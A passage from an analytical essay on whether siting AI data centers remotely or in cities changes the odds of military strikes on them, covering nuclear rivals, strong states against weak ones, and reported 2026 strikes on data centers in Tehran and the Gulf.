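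In peacetime, remote siting probably would not make strikes between nuclear rivals 1.5 times as likely, because C is so large that a data center's location should seldom determine whether a state attacks it. Location would matter more during a war. Delaney notes that if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan, attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish. Many of the consequences that had held both governments back would already have occurred, and a remote campus could look like an easy target.

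### A strong state against a weak one

When a strong state considers striking a much weaker one, C is smaller because the strong state still risks angering allies and provoking small attacks, but not its own destruction. Location can therefore affect the decision more. In the table for a single strike, the expected benefit had to be twice as large to justify hitting the weak opponent's city data center as to justify hitting the remote one.

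In the war with Iran, the nearest real case, being in a city gave data centers little protection. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5, in response to Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers. The Bank Sepah building was bombed six days later. The attackers could choose the hour and weapon, so they may have expected few deaths, or they may have given those deaths little weight. Either would explain why they were willing to bomb data centers in a capital city.

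A low k would make location matter less, even against a weak opponent. If the strong state gave each foreign death a tenth of the weight assumed so far, the remote site would be open to attack at an expected benefit above 101.5 and the city site above 113, a gap of only 11.5 units. Location matters most when the attacker has little to fear from its victim but still cares a good deal about its civilians. A democracy considering a preventive strike in peacetime, with allies watching, might fit that description better than one already fighting a war.

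Such a strike would also usually bring only a modest benefit, because few weak states could build an AI project that threatened a superpower. But when C is low, even a modest benefit can put a leader in the range where the project's location determines whether they strike, as in the example of the three-year delay. A smaller country planning a large AI project therefore has more reason than the United States or China to ask whether an isolated campus would be safe, although the law of war prohibits using a crowded district as a shield.

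Weak states can also retaliate, and they may choose targets outside the strong state's territory. The Intercept describes Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf as the first deliberate attack on private data centers in military history. CSIS calls the damage moderate but the disruption extensive, with effects ranging from banking to consumer services. Iran was already under attack, so it had less to lose from American retaliation than in peacetime. It also hit buildings in countries without nuclear weapons, which was probably less risky than striking the United States.

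An American company that builds abroad therefore cannot count on the protection it would have on American soil. CSIS wants Washington to adopt a deterrence policy that covers data as well as life and health. If potential attackers believed it, that policy would raise C even at a site where a strike might kill nobody.
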